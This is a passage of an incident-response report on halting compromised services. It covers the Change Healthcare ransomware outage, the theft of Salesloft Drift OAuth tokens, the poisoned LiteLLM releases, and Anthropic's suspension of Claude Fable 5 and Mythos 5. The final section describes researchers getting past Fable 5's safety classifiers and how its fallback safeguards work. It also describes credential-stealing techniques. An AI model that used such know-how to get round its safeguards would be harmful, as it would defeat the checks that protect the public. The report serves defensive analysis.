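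Most of that money was probably delayed rather than lost, because providers could submit many of the claims later. The delay could still harm a small practice. According to the House memo, one provider had enough cash for two weeks but needed at least three weeks to switch to another clearinghouse. A pharmacy in Colorado charged patients the full cash price for more than 30 days, and some of them went without their medicines.

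### Company costs and emergency payments

UnitedHealth put its own costs for 2024 at $3.09 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. About $2.2 billion was for the direct response and $867 million was for disruption to its business. The direct response figure includes both rebuilding the clearinghouse and extra medical bills that UnitedHealth paid after suspending some of its checks on care, according to ITPro's *UnitedHealth reveals eye-watering cost of Change Healthcare cyber attack*.

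The company also lent money to providers that were waiting to be paid. It set up the programme within a week of the attack, but its early offers were sometimes too small because it could not see what other insurers owed each provider. UnitedHealth had advanced $6.5 billion by April 26 and lent $9.03 billion over the year. Providers had repaid $4.5 billion by the time it reported its annual results. The loans add to the $3.09 billion cost only where borrowers fail to repay. They give a rough idea of how much cash it takes to keep customers operating when a shared payment service stops.

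On day 18, the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, announced terms for advances of up to 30 days of payments, with full repayment due after 90 days. By then, the provider with two weeks' cash would have run out of money.

In April 2025 the American Medical Association complained about strict repayment demands on practices that were still struggling, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG’s Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Witty had previously said that providers would not have to repay until they judged their business to be back to normal.

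### Separating the harm of the attack from the harm of the halt

The data theft resulted from the intrusion alone. The intruders had copied the data by February 20, so disconnecting on February 21 could not protect it. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but one of the criminals kept a copy of the data and took it to a second gang, which demanded more money. The US health department's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* reports that about 192.7 million people were affected. Change's first report to the department, in July 2024, gave a placeholder of 500, and the final count took another year.

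Disconnecting the service a week earlier might have protected the records, but UnitedHealth had no reason to do so because it had not noticed the intruders.

The outage is harder to divide between the attack and the disconnection, because the ransomware had already disabled many systems when staff cut the connections. If, to use invented numbers, it had locked 70 of 100 applications, disconnecting Change would have deprived customers of only the other 30, and only for as long as those could have kept running safely. In the comparison of p × h with c, only this additional loss belongs in c. The hospital survey and UnitedHealth's accounts both combine the two causes, so neither the 74% nor the $3.09 billion measures the loss from disconnecting alone. Witty called the shutdown "extremely disruptive" but gave no figure for the loss it added.

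Much of the harm came from the slow recovery, regardless of how the outage began. The practice with two weeks' cash could have waited if Change had returned within three days, but after a month it needed a loan, a new clearinghouse or both. Once reconnected, providers still had to submit the backlog, contest rejected claims and match payments to accounts. In the survey, 60% of hospitals expected this to take between two weeks and three months after Change was fully working again.

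Some of the delay was unavoidable. The intruders had controlled the server that manages accounts, so the rest of the old network was hard to trust. Witty told senators that building a new network from scratch was one reason for the long outage, according to MedCity News' *Key Moments from the Change Healthcare Cyberattack Senate Hearing* (2024). Restoring service sooner on the old systems could have let the attackers back in.

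### Why disconnect at once, and why customers had nowhere to go

The case for disconnecting was that the attack could have spread through Change's connections to hospitals, pharmacies and insurers across the country. The team did not know the entry point, and waiting to find it would have left those connections open. Witty testified that there was no evidence of spread to UnitedHealth's other businesses or to any outside organisation. This fits his view that disconnecting worked, though nobody can know whether the ransomware would have spread otherwise. The decision still looks sound, because ransomware inside a hospital could disable the systems that doctors use to treat patients, and much of Change was already unusable.

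Senators mostly criticised what UnitedHealth had failed to do before February 21. Change had spare servers in separate data centres, but UnitedHealth had designed them for the loss of one server or one site, and ransomware can hit the main and spare servers at once. Nebraska's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that Change failed to isolate its backups, which allowed the attacker to disable them too. UnitedHealth replies that it restored services from earlier backups. These accounts can both be true, because a surviving copy of the data can help engineers rebuild a service even if it can't replace that service the same day. A judge has let the lawsuit proceed but has not decided whether the allegations are true.

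Customers had weak fallbacks, partly because some of Change's contracts required them to use Change exclusively, which prevented them from keeping a second clearinghouse ready. Witty told senators that the company was abandoning this requirement. In the hospital survey, 67% of hospitals found it difficult or very difficult to switch clearinghouses. Their workarounds also had limited success, with 81% of hospitals calling them only somewhat successful and another 11% calling them unsuccessful.

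Tulip Tree Healthcare, a community health centre in Indiana, shows why switching clearinghouses in a crisis is hard. Its billing department had two people, and connecting to a new clearinghouse that nobody had certified as secure could have put its cyber insurance at risk. Instead, it sent all its claims on paper by post, and paid for overtime and postage.

The ransomware had encrypted Change's files, so UnitedHealth could not easily warn clients directly, and some first heard of the attack from the news. UnitedHealth resorted to mass emails, social media, medical associations and national conference calls. A contact list kept outside Change's network would have helped.

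One improvised fallback was to waive checks, which required no replacement software. UnitedHealth promised to pay pharmacies for appropriate prescriptions filled in the good-faith belief that the patient was covered, and its insurance business suspended prior authorisation for most outpatient services in its private Medicare plans. When a halted service mainly performs checks, the organisation that requires them can sometimes waive them for a while and accept some errors. But UnitedHealth could not make that decision for its Medicaid and employer plans, because it belonged to state governments and employers.

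### Concentration, recovery time and fallbacks

Concentration made the halt more expensive because many organisations lost the same service at once and then needed the same few substitutes. UnitedHealth argues that its size helped the recovery, since a smaller owner might not have been able to rebuild Change in weeks or lend billions of dollars. That may be true, but a practice could still run out of cash before its loan arrived.

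Concentration also means that most of those who lose money from a halt are outside the company that decides on it. A month after the attack, UnitedHealth told investors that it had not determined that the incident was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. Meanwhile, hospitals were drawing on reserves and taking out private loans. An owner that counts only its own losses will underestimate c and may spend too little on keeping halts short.

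How badly a hospital suffered depended on its cash reserves, whether it had other vendors and how much it relied on Change, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. All the hospitals faced the same disconnection, so these differences are the best evidence that much of the harm from a halt depends on preparation. The association gives no figures for how much each factor mattered.

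UnitedHealth now encourages clients to have at least two alternative channels. *UnitedHealth Bumps Change Hack Cost Estimate to Nearly $2.9B* (Healthcare Innovation, 2024) reports that by October 2024 customers were returning to Change but not bringing back all their business. Some may be keeping a second clearinghouse, which would make the next halt less disruptive for them, while others may have permanently moved part of their work to a rival.

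## Stolen keys from an AI chat agent: Salesloft Drift, 2025

UnitedHealth owned the service it disconnected at Change, so one team could halt it at once. Responsibility was more divided in August 2025, when a thief used keys stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy records from hundreds of companies. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, owned Drift. Salesforce ran the databases that held most of the stolen records, and the records belonged to the companies that used both Drift and Salesforce. Over 16 days, these parties went from halting one of Drift's connections to halting the whole product.

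### Why a chat agent held keys to customer databases

Drift appeared as a chat window on a company's website. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, used it to let any visitor get in touch (Cloudflare, 2025). Drift also recorded sales opportunities in the company's customer database, according to Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep*. A visitor might open a chat at 3 a.m., when no employee was there to log in, so Drift needed ongoing access to the database.

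Companies usually grant such permission through OAuth, a standard for letting one program use an account in another. An administrator clicks "connect" in Drift, logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection. Salesforce then gives Drift an OAuth access token, a long string of characters that Drift sends with its requests in place of a password. A refresh token lets Drift get a new access token when the old one expires, without anyone logging in again.

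Salesforce checks the administrator's password only once, before it issues the token. Anyone who copies the token afterwards can pose as Drift. The attackers got past multi-factor login this way, according to *Cybersecurity Alert*, a notice from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes a related series of thefts in which this kind of access also got around password resets and could look like normal traffic from a trusted app.

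Krebs on Security (2025) reported that customers could link Drift to many other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Some of these links used API keys, which a customer creates in the other service and enters in Drift. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens centrally, but each customer had to revoke its own API keys.

### From first theft to restoration

The intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies store program code, in March 2025, according to The Record. From there the intruder reached Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By the time CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had disclosed their involvement, more than 20 of them security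 vendors. Cloudflare, Zscaler and the software firms JFrog and Elastic gave public accounts.

The thief mainly wanted more keys. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thief exported records in bulk and then searched them for passwords and cloud access keys. Customers sometimes paste these into support requests, so the thief could use records taken from one company to get into accounts at another.

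The dates below come from Larsen and colleagues' report, Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) and Sophos' *Advisory* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Evidence at the time | Who acted, and how widely | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Someone had misused Drift's connection to Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store | Administrators had to reconnect Drift |
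| August 27 | The thefts had run from August 8 to 18, and any Drift connection might be at risk | Salesloft asked customers to replace their API keys | Manual work in every service linked by a key |
| August 28, 04:09 UTC | The cause was still unknown | Salesforce cut off Drift | Drift could no longer exchange data with Salesforce |
| August 28, by 19:16 UTC | Salesloft saw no sign of misuse in its other apps | Salesforce cut off every Salesloft app | Sales teams lost the link to their customer records for ten days |
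| August 28 | A thief had used Drift tokens on August 9 to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts | Google revoked those tokens and disabled Drift's link to Workspace | Drift's email link stopped working |
| September 5 | Every Drift connection was suspect | Salesloft took Drift offline | Customers' websites had no Drift chat for 11 days |
| September 7 | Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, had checked that Drift and Salesloft's other apps were separate | Salesforce reconnected all Salesloft apps except Drift | Customers had to reconcile their records before syncing resumed |
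| September 16 | Salesloft had replaced credentials and tightened access | Salesloft brought Drift back, with links to other services following gradually | Some links were still missing |

### Whether the first response was too narrow

Salesloft and Salesforce were clearly right to revoke the Salesforce tokens on August 20, the day Salesloft detected the problem. Revoking them closed the route the thief was known to be using, and an administrator could restore the connection in a few minutes. The rest of that day's response is harder to defend.

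Salesloft wrongly assured customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. The thief had been reading email through Drift 11 days earlier. When Salesloft gave the assurance, it had seen the thief misuse only one kind of token and did not know how the thief had obtained it. If the thief had copied the Salesforce tokens from Drift's servers, they may well have copied whatever else was there. Elastic found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that Drift's connection to email had exposed one of its accounts.

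Salesloft also asked administrators to reconnect immediately, which put new tokens into a system from which an intruder had just stolen tokens by an unknown route. Nobody had set conditions for restarting. A few days later, Salesloft wrote that it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity. However, its summary of Mandiant's completed investigation dates the intrusion from March 22 to September 5, the day Drift went offline. The summary does not describe what the intruder did after August 20, so the new tokens may have been safe, but Salesloft had no good way of knowing that when it asked administrators to reconnect.

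The unexplained theft was reason enough to revoke keys more widely. If someone has stolen keys from a vendor's store and the vendor cannot show which ones, everyone should treat every key in the store as stolen. Google and Salesloft both took this position, but about a week later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 customers each had four other Drift connections, and that restoring each connection took an administrator five minutes. At $60 an hour, resetting them all would cost about $40,000. If thefts through those connections would cost customers $10 million, a reset that prevented them would be worthwhile if the probability of the thefts was above 0.4%. Keeping the connections off until investigators found the cause would cost much more, so it would need stronger evidence.

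A wider halt on August 20 might have prevented little of the known damage, because the thefts that Google dated had ended by August 18. A franker warning would probably have helped customers more, since revoking Drift's tokens did not disable the passwords and keys in the stolen records. Krebs on Security pointed out that Salesloft's first alert didn't indicate that anyone had stolen tokens. Salesforce's public notice of August 26 mentioned possible access to the data of "a small number of customers". That phrase gave readers little reason to hurry, even if 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers.

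On August 17 the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20 but did not notify Cloudflare until August 23. Salesforce told JFrog the same day, according to JFrog's *Salesforce data incident identified, linked to Third-Party Salesloft Drift* (2025). Cloudflare widened its response on August 25, after receiving more information. It then searched the stolen text and found 104 access tokens for its own services, which it replaced as it found them. It saw no suspicious use of them, but the thief had had more than a week to try them before the search began.

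If Salesloft had warned every Drift customer on August 20 that someone might have stolen their tokens, Cloudflare could have begun its response three days earlier.

### What Salesforce could do that 700 customers could not

Salesforce could disconnect Drift for every customer in one step, including customers who had forgotten the connection existed or never read the notice. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security, but left its token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The thief used the token in the meantime. Salesforce alerted Zscaler about a week after the thefts ended. Sam Curry, Zscaler's security chief, told CyberScoop that the company revoked the token immediately, "even though it didn't really matter by that point".

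A platform owner can also see a pattern that no single customer can. To one company, the theft looked like Drift's account running some unusual searches. Salesforce could in principle see the same few internet addresses running the same searches in hundreds of companies' databases. Its security staff did detect unusual activity, but only after the thief had been exporting data for ten days or more, so this wider view helps little unless someone is watching for the pattern.

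The thief also targeted Okta, which manages logins for other companies. The attempts failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from approved internet addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*. Few companies do this, because it takes days or weeks of manual work with each vendor, according to Okta's security chief, David Bradbury. A platform owner could collect each vendor's addresses once and apply the limit for all customers. This would be narrower than a halt, since the real chat agent would keep working while requests from other addresses failed. But it would not stop an intruder who sent requests from Drift's own servers, which this intruder had reached.

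Bradbury would prefer tokens that work only for the program that received them. The program would have to prove with each request that it holds a matching secret. This would stop a thief who copied only the token, but perhaps not one who also copied the secret from the same servers.

Salesforce could cut Drift off only from its own products, including its databases and Slack, so Google had to do the same for Workspace. Only Salesloft could shut Drift down entirely, and it did so 16 days after detecting the problem. Martin's *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline to ‘Build Security’ Following Hack Targeting Salesforce Customers* reports that Salesloft announced the shutdown on September 2. Customers had three days to prepare. Even after the shutdown, any stolen API key would have kept working until the customer cancelled it.

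### The risk of giving one platform this power

Salesforce's broadest halt also affected software that nobody had shown to be compromised. Salesloft's main product could no longer import customer records from Salesforce or log activity there, and its sales forecasts became unavailable. Sales teams could still make calls, send emails and load contacts from files. Neither company put a figure on the loss. In *Salesforce and Salesloft* (2025), Orum, another sales software firm, had to warn its own customers about errors.

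Salesloft may have had little warning of the cut-off. Its outage log, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), shows staff investigating "reports of disconnects and sync errors" 43 minutes after Salesforce publicly announced it. They posted the cause almost three hours later. A short call beforehand would have let Salesloft prepare its customers without delaying the halt much.

The halt was still defensible because on August 28 nobody could explain how the intruder had got into Drift, and Mandiant had not yet checked whether the intruder could move from there to Salesloft's other software. Mandiant later found that the intruder had looked around the Salesloft environment, but it found no evidence of anything further. The halt lasted about as long as it took to establish this. Salesforce then reconnected the other apps, citing security measures that Mandiant had independently validated.

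A more serious concern is that Salesforce sells its own AI agents, so it can switch off competing products. According to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2025), Salesforce changed its terms in May 2025 to restrict how outside programs could use Slack data, and described the change as strengthening safeguards. The AI search company Glean could no longer keep long-term copies of its customers' Slack data. Companies that had built their own AI models on Slack archives had to redesign them or move to integrations approved by Salesforce, according to the National Law Review. That change was not a response to a breach, and there is no sign that Salesforce had a commercial motive for cutting off Salesloft. But a vendor that saw none of the evidence would struggle to tell whether a cutoff was a real precaution or commercially motivated.

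Salesforce's terms for programs that connect to its services let it suspend a customer's access immediately when it sees a security threat, though it promises reasonable efforts to give notice first. Salesforce needs that speed, so any check on this power has to come after the suspension. The platform owner could show the vendor its evidence within a day, state what the vendor must fix, and let an outside investigator judge whether the vendor has fixed it. Salesforce restored Salesloft's other apps in roughly this way.

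Salesforce used the power again within three months. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that, after unusual activity in apps from Gainsight, another software vendor, Salesforce revoked the tokens for all of Gainsight's connected apps and temporarily removed the apps from its store. In the Salesloft case, it had taken eight days to extend its response from Drift to the vendor's other apps. The wider response still could not make up for late detection. The unauthorised access ran from October 23 to November 19, according to FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* on the Gainsight incident. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an intruder reached customers' Salesforce data through a third vendor, the market research platform Klue.

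Salesforce never published a condition for reconnecting Drift itself. On September 7 it wrote that the app would stay disconnected "until further notice", and it closed its public notice in June 2026 without announcing that it had reconnected Drift. By then Salesloft had announced that it would gradually retire the product.

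## A poisoned AI software library: LiteLLM, 2026

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library, that stole passwords and access keys. The site that distributes the library blocked them within hours, but it could not disable the copies people had already installed or cancel the keys those copies had sent out. Salesforce could disconnect Drift for every customer in one step because it ran the databases that Drift connected to, but nobody could do this for LiteLLM because companies install it on their own machines.

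### What LiteLLM does

LiteLLM is a gateway, like the one in the shop's support chat, that connects applications to more than 100 models. Many companies run it as a central server that all their applications share, with budgets and logs. The server holds a key for each supplier the company uses. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes these as the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems.

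Python programmers usually install the library from PyPI, the Python Package Index. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's usual installs at 15 to 20 million a week. Many of these probably come from build machines, which automatically assemble and test a company's software and may reinstall every library for each job.

### From a security scanner to 119,000 downloads

The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, began with Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known weaknesses. According to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign also reached Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, and another security company, Checkmarx, before LiteLLM.

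LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as a safety check in their automated build process. The altered scanner exposed their PyPI publishing token, which the attackers used to upload their own versions of LiteLLM without going through its release process. The public source code stayed clean, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

According to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* (2026), version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the file that runs the gateway server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM.

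Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, and anything stored in a program's settings. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The code also tried to spread to other servers in the same cluster and install a lasting backdoor.

People noticed the attack because the attackers made a mistake. The startup file in 1.82.8 launched copies of itself until a machine at the company FutureSearch crashed at about 11:48 UTC. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Claude to confirm the malicious code in an isolated environment, and that Claude also suggested the address to write to.

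The attackers then used hundreds of bots to flood the public warning thread on GitHub and closed it as "not planned" from a maintainer's account. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) recorded the closure at 13:03 UTC. A customer who looked there for advice would have found a closed complaint buried in spam. PyPI's form for reporting malware was a safer channel, and 13 people used it.

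### How long the versions were available

PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload of the altered versions to their quarantine, which blocks installation. This is the most credible figure for how long they were available, because PyPI runs the index. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) estimated three hours. LiteLLM's developers wrote that the versions were live for about 40 minutes, which cannot be right because PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload.

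LiteLLM's notice included a user's scripts for searching a company's build records for the altered versions. By default, the scripts covered builds only up to 12:44 UTC, but according to PyPI's figures the versions were available until about 13:11. A company that kept the default would have missed any build from the last 27 minutes or so.

People and machines downloaded the altered versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI calculates from this that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were not pinned to an exact version and so took the newest. The download figure is not a count of victims, because one company's build machines may have downloaded the library hundreds of times and some downloads may have come from researchers.

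PyPI took 72 minutes to act on the first report. If downloads ran at a steady rate, about 56,000 of the 119,000 downloads happened in that time. A quarantine blocks the sound versions of a library along with the bad ones, but PyPI had lifted this one by 20:15 UTC, and existing installations kept working throughout. Given the number of downloads, blocking the library on the first credible report would have been reasonable.

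PyPI now gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers and can quarantine a package automatically when enough of them agree. It did this on March 27, when the same campaign reached telnyx, a telephone library, but the quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, slower than the response for LiteLLM. Automation removes the wait for an administrator, but trusted researchers still have to look at the package first.

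### Why removing the package did not end the incident

By 16:00 UTC, LiteLLM's developers and PyPI had deleted both versions, which stopped new installs from the index. The deletion did not remove 1.82.8 from a server that had installed it at noon, or from a container image (a ready-to-run bundle of a program and everything it needs) built with it.

Many companies also did not know that they used LiteLLM. Agent frameworks and tool connectors install it as a component, so the shop could have received it through a product whose description doesn't mention it. Cesarano and Monperrus found that the AI projects they examined had nearly four lines of code in the packages they depend on for every line of their own. A company that inventories only the software it chose would therefore miss most of the code it runs.

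The stolen keys were the longest-lasting problem, because each one kept working until its owner or the service that issued it revoked it.

Build machines made the theft much larger. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a single build system may assemble container images, publish packages, export AI models and change the settings of live servers, and that it holds credentials for all of it. If the shop tries LiteLLM in a small experiment on its shared build machine, the altered version may be able to copy the keys to the shop's live payment system.

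Serving software has similar shared parts. Companies often build their training and serving software on the same base image, so altering that image changes both. In the 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, this common layer of containers, build tools and monitoring accounted for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of the projects' own code. An attacker can therefore reach an AI system through tools that aren't specific to AI.

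### Leaked data from more than 2,500 organisations

The scale of the theft became public only in August, 20 weeks after the attack. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 stolen files. The security firm matched 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 company domains.

CloudSEK (2026), another security firm, counted more than 2,500 organisations that "may have been potentially affected" and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is almost identical to the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, so it may be a count of files rather than separate pipelines. The two firms' figures for organisations agree much better.

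Companies on the list include Cisco, Samsung, Airbus's US defence business and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. An entry is evidence about whose machine a file came from. CloudSEK rates a match as high-confidence only if the organisation's own domain appears in the captured data (The Hacker News, 2026), but even this does not show that anyone used the stolen keys. Hudson Rock connects the records to recent extortion cases, arguing that they show what the attackers probably held beforehand. That is evidence of opportunity, but an extortionist could have got in another way.

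In August, the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested several of the keys and found that some still worked, even though the affected organisation insisted that it had replaced them. Staff may have created new keys and moved their applications to them without cancelling the old ones. A company can check for this by trying each old key and confirming that the service rejects it.

Hudson Rock reported notifying over 250 organisations within a few days, about a tenth of the domains it had matched. It could not notify the owners of many other records because, as GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) explains, these contain working passwords and keys but no company email address, domain or server name. Records that do identify a company can also be misleading. In one, the email address belonged to the broadcaster SiriusXM but the machine belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz, so a warning based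 on the address would have gone to the wrong security team.

Companies therefore could not rely on others to tell them. GitGuardian recommends placing honeytokens among real keys. These are fake keys that raise an alarm when anyone tries to use them. A honeytoken on an affected build machine could have alerted the company without anyone identifying it first, but only once a thief tried to use the fake key.

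### Pausing without a central switch

Each company had to carry out its own halt. For the shop, this would have meant four kinds of work.

The shop first pauses automatic builds and pins LiteLLM to version 1.82.6, the last one before the attack. Without the pin, the next build could reinstall an altered version, either from PyPI while it is still available there or later from a copy stored on the shop's own network.

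Next, the shop can set its firewall to block connections to the addresses that LiteLLM's developers listed, which cuts off the malware's known way of sending data out. The developers added a second address to their notice two days after the attack, so malware at a company that had blocked only the first could still send data to the second.

The shop then rebuilds the affected machines and container images from clean files, because a backdoor outside LiteLLM's own folder can survive uninstalling the library. LiteLLM's notice suggested using pip, the standard Python installer, to check which version was installed. But pip is itself a Python program, so running it on a machine with version 1.82.8 could start the malware again. The notice also gave a safer command that searches for the malicious file without starting Python.

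Replacing keys takes the most work and should start at once for the most dangerous ones, such as the payment key. Staff have to do it from an unaffected machine, or the malware may steal the new keys too. Datadog advises assuming that every credential on a machine that installed either version has been stolen. LiteLLM and CloudSEK advise replacing keys without waiting for proof of misuse. The advice is sound because that proof may never come, or may come as an extortion demand.

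The support chat might need to be offline only briefly. If the shop keeps a clean copy of 1.82.6 and can replace its model and payment keys quickly, the chat can return while staff work through the less urgent credentials. A company without the inventory of keys on the readiness list faces a longer halt, because it does not know when it has replaced them all.

LiteLLM's developers also paused, stopping all new releases until they had reviewed how they publish software. They hired Mandiant to help and compared the contents of every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the public source code. This gave customers a list of versions they could safely return to, which is much harder to produce for model weights. Releases resumed on March 30 with version 1.83.0, built by a new system that separated the stages of the release process.

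### Avoiding the newest version

Pinning was also the best protection before the March attack. LiteLLM's official container image specified exact versions of its components, and customers who used it were not affected. PyPI recommends going further with a lock file, which records each package's version number and digital fingerprint so that an installer rejects a file that has changed.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both March versions, which were available for less than three hours. But it may also make a company wait three days for an urgent security fix. PyPI therefore advises combining a cooldown with a tool that checks for known vulnerabilities, and two common update tools already exempt security fixes from the cooldown by default.

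A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the problem before it ends. Security researchers scan new packages, but in this case the warning came from a user whose machine crashed. If the attackers had written their startup file more carefully, the altered versions could have stayed available longer, perhaps longer than the cooldown.

### A separate compromise in October

The LiteLLM attack reported in late 2026 was a different event. On October 21, attackers published an altered version 1.107.0. When GitGuardian updated its account in November, it found no source linking the two attacks, and the known sequence of events gives good reason to treat them as separate.

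*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a mistake on May 27, two months after the first attack. LiteLLM's staff accidentally put the master key for an internal system of AI agents into a public file. They removed the file within hours and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On October 10, an intruder used the key to enter the agent system and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The agents needed GitHub access to propose code changes, but this token gave them control of every project.

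| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Way in | Publishing token exposed through Trivy | Master key left valid after staff published it by mistake |
| Route to PyPI | Direct upload by the attackers | LiteLLM's own release system |
| Time available on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official container images | Unaffected | Altered for about 2 hours 40 minutes |
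| Pause in releases | Six days | About two days, by the developers' estimate |

Using the official container image had protected customers in March, but it did not necessarily protect them in October. According to Cornelißen, the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to altered images for a time. Customers who had requested a specific older version were unaffected, as were those on LiteLLM's private enterprise release. Removing the images took almost an hour longer than blocking the package on PyPI, because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access.

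The October incident also showed the limits of the fixes made after March. LiteLLM had adopted a PyPI feature called Trusted Publishers, which replaces a long-lived publishing token with short-lived ones and lets users detect a release that did not come from the project's usual system. This would have helped against the direct uploads in March, but in October the usual system built and signed the altered version, so the signature was valid.

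Cesarano and Monperrus describe how a build system under an attacker's control can put malicious code into its output and still produce valid signatures. They give the early 2026 LiteLLM compromise as their example, but those attackers bypassed the build system. The description fits what happened in October much better.

LiteLLM's usual approval rule might have stopped the release. It required human approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish repairs faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the intruder had stolen tokens from two engineers. Jensen and Wang note that the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, but this would have left more conspicuous traces.

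Since November 15, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored signing key, so attackers have one less key to steal. This alone would not stop someone who controls the release system.

LiteLLM's containment in October was much broader than Salesloft's first response to the Drift thefts. Its staff locked the public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account they were confident the intruder had not touched. They also decided to revoke all tokens for internal systems and suppliers, although they believed they had already traced the ones the intruder could have reached. This was a sensible precaution because the company had previously left a key valid after deciding to revoke it.

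## The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026

Anthropic can centrally shut off the models it hosts, which nobody could do for LiteLLM. On June 12, 2026, it withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide because of a US government order. Fable 5 returned 19 days later. The government was worried about a jailbreak. No one had broken into Anthropic or altered the models, and people still disagree about whether the jailbreak was serious enough to count as a compromise.

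### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released both models on June 9. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so Anthropic offered it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software.

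Safety classifiers check each conversation with Fable 5, and when one blocks a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made the classifiers block many requests that were probably safe, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

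Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak. It distinguishes three kinds. Minor jailbreaks only unlock answers in the safety margin, narrow harmful ones unlock a single dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

### From a phone call to a worldwide halt

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 just after its release, found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026),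 in *The week that changed AI*.

At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's finding, and the agency concluded that users could get past the safeguards, eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports.

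The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time to take down both models within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

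| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | The general public (Fable 5); vetted organisations (Mythos 5) |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals out | No customers |
| June 26 | The department exempted a list of organisations | More than 100 US companies and agencies (Mythos 5 only) |
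| June 30 | The department withdrew its order | No immediate change |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Customers worldwide (Fable 5); approved US organisations, with others to follow (Mythos 5) |

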